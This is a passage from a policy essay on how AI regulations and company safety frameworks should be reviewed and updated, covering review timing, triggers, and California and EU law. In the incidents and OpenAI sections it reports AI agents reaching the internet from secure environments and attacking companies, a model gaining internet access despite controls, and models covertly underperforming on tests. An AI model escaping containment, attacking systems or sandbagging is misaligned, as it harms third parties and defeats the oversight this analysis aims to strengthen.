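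Rules can stay in force long after the reason for them is gone. At the IRGC conference, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University described a requirement to add extra metal to cast parts, which regulators introduced when nobody fully understood casting. Engineers understand it well now, but the requirement remains. Morgan warned that regulators could make the same mistake with 3D-printed metal parts and lose many of the technology's benefits.

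#### Trans fats

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certified trans fats as "generally recognized as safe" in 1976. In 1993 researchers who had followed a large group of nurses linked the fats to heart disease. A White House official wrote to the FDA about the problem in 2001. According to Oye, the FDA acted between 2003 and 2013, first requiring labels, then declaring the fats unsafe and moving to ban them.

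The first labeling rule came 10 years after the nurses study, and the FDA did not judge trans fats unsafe until 20 years after the study. Oye estimates that the delay caused between 7,000 and 30,000 deaths a year.

If the FDA had been required to review its 1976 decision every five years, a review would have been due in 1996, three years after the study. The agency might still have been late, as EPA was, or waited for more evidence, but officials would have had to give a reason for leaving the decision unchanged.

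#### The test for mad cow disease

The US Department of Agriculture used a single laboratory method to confirm suspected cases of mad cow disease. When its laboratory scientists recommended additional tests, officials at headquarters refused. According to a report that Oye quotes, they refused because the method was internationally recognized as the "gold standard" and they believed other tests would undermine confidence in the department's procedures.

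Several of the additional tests later came back positive. The department then began to use a second method alongside the first.

The scientists closest to the technology had noticed the problem, but they couldn't make anyone act on it. A scheduled review would have helped only if the reviewers had asked those scientists and had the authority to order the tests. A review can also find nothing if the officials running it treat doubts about a rule as a threat to its credibility.

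The department had little other information that could have exposed the mistake. It tested about 0.05% of cattle and had found 2 cases, while Japan tested all of its cattle and had found 20. With so little testing, the department could not conclude from a low count of cases that the disease was rare.

#### Aviation

Unlike the other two cases, aviation has a permanent body whose job is to find gaps in the existing rules. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and sends its recommended changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

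The National Transportation Safety Board used to be part of the Department of Transportation. In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted carrying out the board's recommendations. Congress made the board independent the following year. McCray and colleagues cite a finding that it has since made well over 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and that authorities have carried out more than 80% of them.

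That percentage isn't comparable with the rate of change after scheduled reviews, because the board nearly always starts with a known problem and some recommendations are minor. Accidents provide useful evidence because they are hard to hide and wreckage and flight recorders usually reveal the cause.

Investigating a disaster does not always lead to a wider review. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA fixed the seal that had failed. Two years later, the National Academies advised NASA to test its designs continually and use the results to manage risk. NASA chose a more limited set of tests, and in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia. Oye's slides present this as a warning but leave open whether the approach NASA rejected was necessary.

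### Comparing the cases

| Case | Required review | On time? | Did reviewers find the rule outdated? | Did the rule change, and how quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle limits | Every five years, by law | Rarely | Yes, both the measure and the limit | Yes, usually after 6 to 16 years; the early revision took under 3 |
| Nutrition guidelines | About every five years, by custom | Until 1995 | They updated values, but the number of errors is unclear | Yes, regularly until 1995 and irregularly since |
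| Car standards | Once, before the final four years | Yes | No in 2017, yes in 2018 | Yes, 8 years after the government set them |
| Trans fats | None | – | Outside researchers did, in 1993 | Yes, 10 years later for labels and 20 for safety |
| Mad cow test | None | – | Laboratory scientists asked for more tests; headquarters refused | Yes, after other tests came back positive |
| Aviation safety | After every accident | – | Often | Usually, though the time varies |

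The particle, nutrition and aviation programs are the clearest successes, and in all three, one group assesses the evidence and another decides what to do about it. McCray and colleagues found this separation in every case of planned adaptation they identified. In the mad cow case, the officials who defended the test could also refuse to have it checked. Separation doesn't always prevent political reversals, as the particle limits show, but it makes it harder for officials to quietly ignore a finding.

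All three also had people whose job was to produce or collect evidence. Without such people, a regulator may learn little. The FDA's older system for monitoring approved drugs, for example, relied on busy doctors to suspect that a drug was causing harm, question their own choice of treatment and then file a report. After the painkiller Vioxx was found to have serious side effects, the Institute of Medicine proposed in 2006 that regulators review all the evidence on each new drug five years after it reached the market. It also proposed a new organization to find money for the studies, because scheduling a review would not fund them.

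Only the particle limits had both a legal duty to decide and a right to sue. Nutrition scientists updated their guidelines for decades without either, so reviews can work without them while funding and goodwill last. They matter when an agency would rather do something else. Without them, the PM2.5 limit would probably have come later than 1997.

Oye points out that the scheduled programs that worked all set standards, such as a safe level of pollution or an adequate amount of a vitamin. Reviewers had to decide whether a standard was still valid, without having to rewrite the rules that companies follow to meet it. The record is therefore more encouraging for reviews of an AI compute threshold or a list of tests than for reviews of an entire AI law.

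This evidence comes from very few cases, none chosen at random. Oye picked the particle limits and aviation as exemplary cases, and trans fats and mad cow testing as cautionary ones. Oye also worked with McCray on the survey that supplies much of the other evidence, and both favor planned adaptation. Researchers who looked for late, expensive reviews that achieved nothing could probably find as many. The cases are also all American. McCray and colleagues mention that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has provisions for adapting to new information, but they did not study how well those provisions have worked.

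The largest difference between air pollution and AI is how fast AI changes. The human body does not change between reviews, so a particle limit based on old studies may be too weak but still addresses the same harm. EPA's fastest revision took 33 months. In that time, the computation needed for a given AI capability would fall almost sevenfold if it halved every year, and more than 500-fold at Epoch AI's best guess of the rate.

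## How often should reviews happen, and what should trigger an early one?

Even with yearly reviews, the evidence behind a rule will be more than a year old by the time the next revision takes effect. Reviewers need time to analyze and publish what they have collected, and legislators need time to act on it, so the evidence is already old when a revised rule takes effect. It then keeps aging until the rule is revised again.

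### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a review comes out every *I* months, its data are *L* months old on publication (the evidence lag), and amending the rule takes another *A* months. When the revised rule takes effect, its evidence is *L* + *A* months old. The next revision takes effect *I* months later. Just before then, the age of the evidence reaches its maximum:

*I* + *L* + *A*

The EU provides real values for all three. Article 112 of the AI Act requires a yearly review of the bans and high-risk uses, so *I* is 12 months. The incident data in the first review were almost 12 months old when the Commission published it. The Digital Omnibus took a little over eight months, from its proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026. The total is 32 months, or 68 months for the parts of the Act that the Commission reviews every four years. Both totals are optimistic,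 because they hold only if reviews come out on time and the Commission proposes an amendment on the day it publishes its findings.

How much AI changes in that time depends on the indicator. An indicator that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months. METR originally found that the time horizon of AI agents doubled about every 7 months, which means it would grow 3.3-fold in a year and 116-fold in four years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives two shorter doubling times, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

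| Time passed | Growth if the indicator doubles every 7 months | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (the yearly interval alone) | 3.3-fold | 7-fold | 17-fold |
| 20 months (the EU's evidence lag and amendment time) | 7-fold | 25-fold | 115-fold |
| 32 months (all three together) | 24-fold | 170-fold | 2,000-fold |
| 48 months (a four-year interval alone) | 116-fold | 2,300-fold | 87,000-fold |

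The largest figures are not forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in that METR update, had a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. An 87,000-fold increase would mean a task of more than 200 working years, which nobody could use as a test. Rounding alone also has a large effect. METR rounds its long-run doubling time from 196 days to 7 months, which lowers the projected growth over four years from 175-fold to 116-fold.

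Equal multiples also don't mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Still, AI has also changed rapidly by a measure other than METR's. Prabhakar and colleagues cite evidence that using AI of a given ability became over 280 times cheaper in the two years to late 2024, which means that the cost halved about every three months.

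Because the formula is a sum, each month saved at any stage of the process lowers the maximum age of the evidence by a month. If the Commission cut its evidence lag from 12 months to 2, that maximum would fall from 32 months to 22. To get the same result by reviewing more often, it would have to publish a review every two months.

#### How much experience each review has

Frequent reviews also leave little time to see how the last change worked. A change takes effect *A* months after the review that led to it, and the data for the next review end *L* months before publication. The next review can therefore draw on this many months of experience with the changed rule:

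*I* − *L* − *A*

With the EU's values, that is 12 − 12 − 8 = −8, so the data for the next yearly review would end eight months before the changed rule took effect. The review after that would have four months of experience with the changed rule, and a review four years after the one that led to the change would have 28. To give every review at least a year of experience, the Commission would need to space reviews at least 32 months apart, unless it shortened the two delays.

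A longer interval between reviews gives reviewers more experience with a rule but leaves the rule relying on older evidence. Reducing the evidence lag or the amendment time improves both. Reviewers need this experience mainly to judge whether a rule works, and much less to judge whether it still fits the technology, so there is no reason to review both on the same schedule.

### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous monitoring

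A fixed date makes officials look at a rule even if nobody has complained and no measurement has changed. Of the three methods, only this one can prompt a search for harms nobody has thought of, since nobody can set a trigger for them. But a fixed date can be badly timed. The incident data for the EU's first review, for example, ended seven months before the Grok scandal.

A trigger removes the wait for the next scheduled review, but not the time needed to amend the rule. The Grok scandal worked as an informal trigger, and the resulting ban still took more than 11 months to apply, although legislators could add it to an existing bill. Without that bill, the change would probably have taken longer.

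Continuous monitoring means collecting evidence all the time, which mainly shortens the evidence lag. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) traces how evidence is supposed to move under the AI Act. Companies produce it when they develop and test their systems. National authorities, the AI Office and advisory bodies combine it and pass it to the Commission, which can propose or make changes. The paper finds that the Act lacks a clear technical basis for moving this information at scale.

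Its suggested remedy involves sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The UK's financial regulator opened the first in 2016, more than 70 jurisdictions have copied the idea, and the AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI. If sandboxes tested accuracy, robustness and bias in the same way everywhere, regulators could combine the results. But Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that companies fear a sandbox won't protect them from penalties under other laws, such as the rules on medical devices. The companies that take part may be unusually confident in their products, so regulators shouldn't treat those companies as typical.

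Monitoring also doesn't oblige anyone to make a decision, which is the problem with the ten topics the Commission is monitoring. It works better when officials have to answer for the results, either on a fixed date or once a measurement crosses a set level.

#### The International AI Safety Report's schedule

The International AI Safety Report shows how to keep evidence current without starting over each time. About a hundred independent experts write it with the backing of about 30 countries. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In between, the team published two shorter "key updates", one in October 2025 on new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and one in November 2025 on technical safeguards and risk management.

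The team explained that one annual publication couldn't keep pace with a field where important changes can happen within months or even weeks. For readers interested in capabilities, the October update cut the longest wait for new findings from about a year to less than nine months. It could appear quickly because it covered only a few subjects and left the rest to the next full edition. The experts only assess evidence, so a legislature that copied their schedule would still need time to turn findings into law.

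### Choosing triggers

A useful trigger has a threshold, someone with the authority to declare it met, and a deadline for the resulting review. The thresholds below are examples.

| Trigger | Possible threshold | Who could declare it | How somebody could game it | How officials could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model reaches a warning level set below the point at which an assumption fails | A public testing institute | The developer delays access, or the model underperforms covertly | Testers skip the model, or the test is saturated |
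| Open availability | An open-weight model matches an ability that worried legislators | A public testing institute | The developer publishes results only from a weak setup | Someone improves the model after the test |
| Serious incident | One confirmed case that no provision covers | The authority that receives incident reports | The company classifies the event as something milder | The law's definition of an incident leaves it out |
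| Number of covered models | Twice as many as officials forecast | The regulator | Developers keep their training computation secret | Outside estimates arrive months late |
| AI's contribution to AI research | A developer progresses twice as fast as its staff and computing power would explain | An independent assessor | The developer withholds evidence | The evidence has several plausible explanations |
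| Petition | Five national authorities ask for a review | The authorities themselves | An industry organizes petitions against a rule it dislikes | The people affected don't know that AI was involved |

#### Capability triggers

Officials need time to respond, so they should set the warning level well below the point at which the assumption fails. If evidence arrives 2 months late and an amendment takes 8 months, an indicator that doubles every 131 days will grow fivefold before the new rule takes effect. The warning level should therefore be a fifth of the failure value. For example, if human oversight is expected to fail once agents can complete 40-hour tasks, the review should begin when they can complete 8-hour tasks. If the indicator doubles every 89 days instead, the review should begin at less than 4 hours.

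An early warning level is also easier to measure. METR's estimates become unreliable above 16 hours, so testers could detect an 8-hour horizon but could not be sure of a 40-hour one.

Even at lower levels, a change in the measurement can set off a trigger. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. Only the new estimate would have met a three-hour trigger. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the other times.

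ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much such uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, a trigger set at a fixed horizon would then go off about five months early or late. The doubling time is therefore a safer basis than the horizon for planning the interval between reviews, but a trigger for an early review still has to use the horizon.

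A trigger based on relative growth would avoid this problem but go off too often. If every doubling of the time horizon required a review, officials would have to start nearly three reviews a year at the slower of METR's two recent growth rates and four at the faster one.

The uncertainty is easier to tolerate if the trigger leads only to a short check of one provision. A false alarm then takes a few weeks of work, while a missed signal can leave an outdated rule in place until the next scheduled review. The check could reasonably start when the upper end of an estimate's range crosses the warning level. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end was more than 12 hours, well over twice the central estimate.

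A capability trigger also requires someone to run the tests. METR warns that because its capacity is limited, it may publish measurements some time after a model's release or skip the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A law that relies on a capability trigger should fund the testing and treat a missing measurement as a reason to look more closely.

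#### Incidents and company evidence

In July 2026, AI agents in internal use at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Members of Congress demanded urgent action. A well-designed incident trigger would have required officials to ask within weeks whether existing rules covered AI systems in internal use. The American frontier laws contain no such trigger for officials.

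Some triggers would depend on evidence that only the developer has. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusually deep access so that they could judge how much AI was speeding up its research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check whether a threshold has been crossed. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government that wanted to use such a trigger would need its own right to see the evidence.

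Governments have also acted without a published trigger. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models over concerns about their hacking ability. Officials can act fast this way and respond to something no list of triggers anticipated. But the White House has decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats companies alike or has overlooked a model that met its criteria. These interventions also applied only to particular models and didn't change the rules.

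### How aviation handles changed tools

Aircraft makers use software tools to produce and check the code that flies a plane, and they have to show that those tools can be trusted. A standard called DO-330 defines when a change means that a company must qualify a tool again. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes three cases:

1. **Nothing relevant has changed.** The company can reuse the tool if its version, level of qualification, supporting records, requirements and operating environment are all the same as before.
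2. **Only the environment has changed.** The company can reuse the tool if it demonstrates that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply.
3. **The tool has changed.** The company must requalify it, but an impact analysis determines which parts of the earlier approval remain valid.

A change counts if it affects the relationship between the tool's output and the safety objectives that the output is supposed to support, regardless of the change's size. A trigger for early review of AI rules could work the same way. For example, a modest improvement in AI hacking ability could undermine a rule that assumes attacks need experts, while a new model might set records on every benchmark without affecting a rule about labeling AI-generated images. The early review would cover only the provisions whose assumptions the change affects.

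DO-330 also places the burden of proof on the company, which can't rely on the old approval unless it shows that the new environment is equivalent. By contrast, people treat AI rules as suitable until somebody shows that they aren't. Automatically invalidating a law would be dangerous, since people would lose its protection while legislators argued about a replacement. A legislature could instead keep the rule in force and, once a trigger is met, require the responsible agency to publish evidence that the assumption still holds or propose a correction.

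The comparison is imperfect because a company knows when it has changed its own tool, but nobody notifies a legislature when AI has changed. Aviation regulators also acknowledge that their usual methods don't work for AI systems themselves, whose behavior can't be traced line by line to a set of requirements. Zietsman, who uses the comparison to promote a framework for writing AI governance documents, argues that the documents can still state when they stop being valid. Each would specify three things, which few AI laws do: the events that require a new check, the maximum time between checks and the person responsible for starting one.

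### Stability or adaptation?

If a rule is revised often, people may put off complying with it or invest less in the products it covers because they expect it to change again. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite surveys that link uncertainty about the AI Act to hesitant investment and uneven preparation, though much of that uncertainty came from missing technical standards and unclear wording. The Omnibus added to the uncertainty. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the regulation that postponed them entered into force only six days earlier. A company that had gambled on a delay therefore saved some money compared with one that had prepared on time and spent earlier than it needed to.

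Each revision also requires companies to pay for new legal advice, documents and training, and a small company has fewer sales over which to spread that cost. Reviews can also take staff away from enforcement, because the people who understand a rule well enough to review it are often the people who enforce it. British departments already fall behind on reviews due every five years, so if full reviews were annual, many would probably be late or superficial. As the arithmetic above shows, they would also usually come too soon to judge the last change.

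The history of the AI Act suggests that broad wording can cover inventions a law's drafters never imagined, but only up to a point, which weakens one argument for stable rules. The first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as hiring or policing. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on a model that could write poems, produce software or answer medical questions. No interpretation of "intended purpose" could place such a model in one category, so legislators added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. This was fairly easy because they had not yet adopted the law.

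This is a strong argument for being able to reopen a law's basic categories, but a weaker one for frequent changes. A yearly check of Annex III, if it had existed then, could have added uses to the list but not fixed the underlying problem, which required a broad review and full legislation.

Advocates of adaptive regulation, which is designed to change as evidence comes in, also argue that rules can change without undermining certainty. Under EU case law, people must be able to know precisely what a rule requires of them, which is compatible with changing it in an orderly way. If the dates, triggers and procedure are public, companies can see a change coming. These advocates also point out that an outdated rule causes problems of its own, and that a review can relax a duty as well as tighten it.

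The point about public procedures is only partly convincing. A company designing a product for 2028 needs to know what the rule will require then, but it can learn from a published procedure only when the rule might change. Long notice periods would help, but they would also lengthen the amendment process, so the evidence behind a change would be older by the time it applied. Legislators have to decide case by case how much delay that certainty is worth. Four months' notice was enough for the ban on nudification apps, while a new testing duty for medical AI might need two years.

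Regulators can also misjudge the balance because some effects leave no records, such as products that nobody developed because of a rule. They can count incidents and ask companies what compliance costs, but for undeveloped products they have only rough indications from interviews with investors and comparisons between countries with stricter and looser rules.

### A light yearly check and a full review every few years

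A framework can have frequent checks and infrequent changes, because most of the benefits of frequent review come from checking the rules and most of the drawbacks come from changing them. The AI Act already sets different review intervals for different parts, but its first yearly review was a large exercise that was published late and used old data.

A lighter check would start from a written list of the framework's technical assumptions. Once a year, a small team would compare each indicator's latest value with its warning level, look for recent incidents that no provision covers, and mark each assumption as holding, uncertain or failed. The team would use data no more than two months old and hold no general consultation. If every assumption held, the published result might be a few pages long. If one had failed, the agency would have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to review the provisions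 that depend on it.

The full review would take place every three or four years. Three years is slightly longer than the 32 months needed for a year of experience at the EU's present speed. Reviewers would assess whether the rules work, search systematically for blind spots and question the framework's basic categories. A trigger could start a targeted review at any time. Legislators could bring minor changes into force together on one date each year and let urgent ones go ahead immediately.

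If the evidence lags by two months and an amendment takes eight, then with a yearly check the evidence could be up to 22 months old when the corrected rule takes effect. A trigger that worked perfectly would cut that to 10 months. If the indicator doubles every 131 days, it would grow about 35-fold in 22 months and fivefold in 10. Better scheduling can't shorten the remaining 10 months. To do that, legislators would have to write rules for the abilities they expect AI to have when the rules take effect, or let somebody change selected details without a new law.

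Officials could fill in the light check mechanically, marking every assumption as holding because that creates no work. Fixed warning levels, published data and an occasional second opinion from a team that hadn't seen the first team's answers would make this harder. No AI regulator has yet run this combination for long enough to show whether it works.

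## Who should carry out a review, and what should its findings be able to change?

A good reviewer would understand the technology, see all the relevant evidence and have no stake in the outcome. Nobody available to review an AI framework meets all three conditions. AI companies understand the technology best and see the most evidence, but they have to pay to comply with any rule that a review tightens.

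| Reviewer | Expertise | Access to information | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body that runs the framework | Knows where the rules cause trouble; may know less about AI | Depends on its legal powers | A critical finding reflects on its own work |
| A legislature | Strong on public priorities, weak on technology | Hearings, and whatever agencies pass on | Voters, and lobbying from several sides |
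| An independent panel | Can be high | Only what a law or an agreement provides | Members may have worked for a company under review, or hope to |
| The regulated company | Highest | Complete | Bears the cost of stricter rules |

The body that runs a framework doesn't always see the evidence. California gave the review of its definitions to the Department of Technology, which ordinarily approves and oversees the state's own technology projects. The most revealing material goes to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on the bill. That office receives the largest developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, and must restrict these to staff with a specific need to know. It is unclear whether the department's reviewers would qualify.

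The EU's AI Office can see far more. The 2026 amendment, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets it order the companies it supervises to explain their AI systems and give it access to them. It can also inspect their premises and appoint outside experts. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, which proposed the AI Act and would have to admit any mistakes in it.

An independent panel can keep its distance from both the regulator and the companies, but the pool of qualified people is small. For example, *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, discloses that since finishing their work on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are not evidence of bias, but a panel whose members might soon work for a company they are reviewing needs rules on disclosure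 and on how soon they may take such a job.

Legislators can change anything in a law, but they often have little time to examine it. SB 53's last major amendments, dated 5 September 2025, came six days before the committee hearing and changed who the law covered, the penalties and the review clause. The committee's analysis warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

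Dividing the work makes more sense than choosing one reviewer. A company can supply evidence, a panel can judge whether an assumption still holds, and officials or legislators can decide how to respond. *Trust but Verify* describes a similar division in SB 53, under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check what they disclose.

### Company safety frameworks

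A developer that reassesses its own safety framework is judging its own work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to update the policy periodically, with a procedure for doing so, among the features that recur in these frameworks.

California turned that intention into a yearly duty for the largest developers, a group that should include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which owns Google DeepMind. They must publicly justify any material change within 30 days, follow the framework they have published, and not make materially false statements about following it. But the law doesn't prescribe any particular standards, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out, so a developer can weaken its framework and still comply if it publishes the new version with its reasons and follows it. It can also redact trade secrets and security details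 if it keeps the full text for five years and, where it safely can, describes and justifies the redactions.

Companies that sign the EU code of practice have a similar yearly duty. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account, reports that OpenAI also committed under EU rules to consider, at least every six months, whether its reports on its most capable models need updating.

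#### How OpenAI's rules changed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet the California and EU requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. This leaves OpenAI free to go beyond the law, but it may also mean that the legal duty to justify changes doesn't cover promises that appear only in the older document.

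Company insiders decide what happens under both frameworks. According to Blockport, those who can propose updates to the newer one include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

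The revisions since 2025 have gone in both directions:

| Date | Change | Effect | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Separate reports on whether safeguards work | Tighter | More capable models |
| April 2025 | Permission to relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser, if OpenAI uses it | Growing competition |
| May 2026 | A formal assessment of the new framework at least once a year | Tighter | California's law and the EU code |
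| August 2026 | More isolation and monitoring of models during training and testing | Tighter | The attack on Hugging Face, and evidence about a new model |
| September 2026 | A call for safety documentation before major training runs continue | Tighter, but partly an aspiration | The same events |
| November 2026 | Training without internet access, a fast stop and reviews between stages | Tighter | A research model's access to the internet |

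OpenAI's permission to relax its own requirements attracted the most attention in 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributes this permission to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

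The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI revised the framework shortly after reports that it had cut the time it spent on safety reviews. OpenAI's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

OpenAI tightened its precautions in August 2026 after two events, neither of them a scheduled review. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity tests. On 7 August, the company concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also isolated risky work more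 strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring.

This episode exposed a weak assumption in OpenAI's rules. The company had considered internal use of its strongest models and their main training runs the most dangerous activities, so it had concentrated its monitoring there. It had not monitored every training run or other use in which models had tools. The attack came from testing models for hacking ability, which was outside these priorities. The new rules require monitoring for all such tests on models above a certain capability.

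The framework's written threshold did prove useful, because it already required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. OpenAI published its new measures 11 days after its preliminary finding about Astra, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on 1 September. No legislature could have acted that fast, and that speed is the best reason to keep companies involved in reviewing their own rules.

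A company can loosen its rules just as quickly, and it has a financial reason to. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Whenever the company reviews its safeguards, someone can point to that figure, while the attacks that monitoring prevented will be harder to count.

#### The changes of November 2026

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged how hard it would be to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power.

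Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access despite the August controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out rules for three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. The most advanced training now takes place without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's systems automatically stop the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the systems can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The total delay also includes the time the monitors take to notice a problem.

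These rules cover the period before a model's release, which many laws do not. But OpenAI wrote them, decides whether a model has passed each review and can rewrite them. Outsiders also know little about who carries out the reviews. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A law that required companies to name the people responsible for each review and list their other duties would make such disputes easier to settle.

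#### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

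Evaluators now get much more access than they used to. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. For its 2025 review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees, but its staff did not work inside the company.

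The comparison with bank examiners makes the new arrangements look stronger than they are. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter and can report what they find to a regulator with power over the bank, while AI evaluators need the company's agreement, which it can decline to renew. Redactions can also remove what outsiders most need to know, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. Even a short delay in publishing a report could matter if the model is released first.

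These evaluators mainly assess models, safeguards and incidents, not the company's framework. An agreement could also ask them to review whether each assumption in the framework still holds and whether a recent change made it weaker. In July 2026, METR published a related proposal on what questions outside investigators should answer, and what access they might need, after an AI agent defies human intentions.

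Governments haven't settled on how much they will rely on such arrangements. In October the White House and several leading companies issued a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards the commitment as a step toward self-regulation that is good in many ways but leaves questions open. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* goes further, calling for public institutions that can test models before release and for rules that governments repeatedly strengthen as capabilities grow.

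### What a finding can do

Even an excellent review achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. The table ranks the possible effects of a finding from weakest to strongest:

| Effect | Example | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | California's Department of Technology on SB 53 | The rule stays | Legislators can ignore it |
| Requires a public reply | EPA, when it rejects its scientific committee's advice on air quality | The rule stays, but officials have broken a duty | The reply may be empty |
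| Permits a delegated act | The Commission, on the compute threshold and high-risk uses | The rule stays | It reaches only selected details |
| Lets the rule lapse | None of the AI frameworks compared earlier | The rule disappears | Inaction removes protection |

#### How California's power to update became advice

California first considered letting a state body update the rules in its frontier AI law, but the final law only requires one to give advice. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have created a Board of Frontier Models with the power to change, by regulation, which models the law covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Early drafts of its successor, SB 53, gave a similar power to the Attorney General. Under the final law, the Department of Technology advises the Legislature, which must adopt any change itself, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains.

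The committee's analysis lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gives no argument of principle for it. The list also includes removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030. SB 53 lost an outside check on companies and a quick way to correct its definitions at about the same time.

The outcome is odd given why Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he called adaptability critical and wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself." The expert group he then commissioned advised policymakers to create ways to update thresholds and replace the underlying measures. The department can recommend both, including a definition based on what models can do, but it can't put either into effect.

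Advice takes a long time to become law. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. Even if legislators adopted the department's first recommendations in 2027, the new definition would not apply until 19 months after public input closed in June 2026.

#### The case for leaving it to legislators

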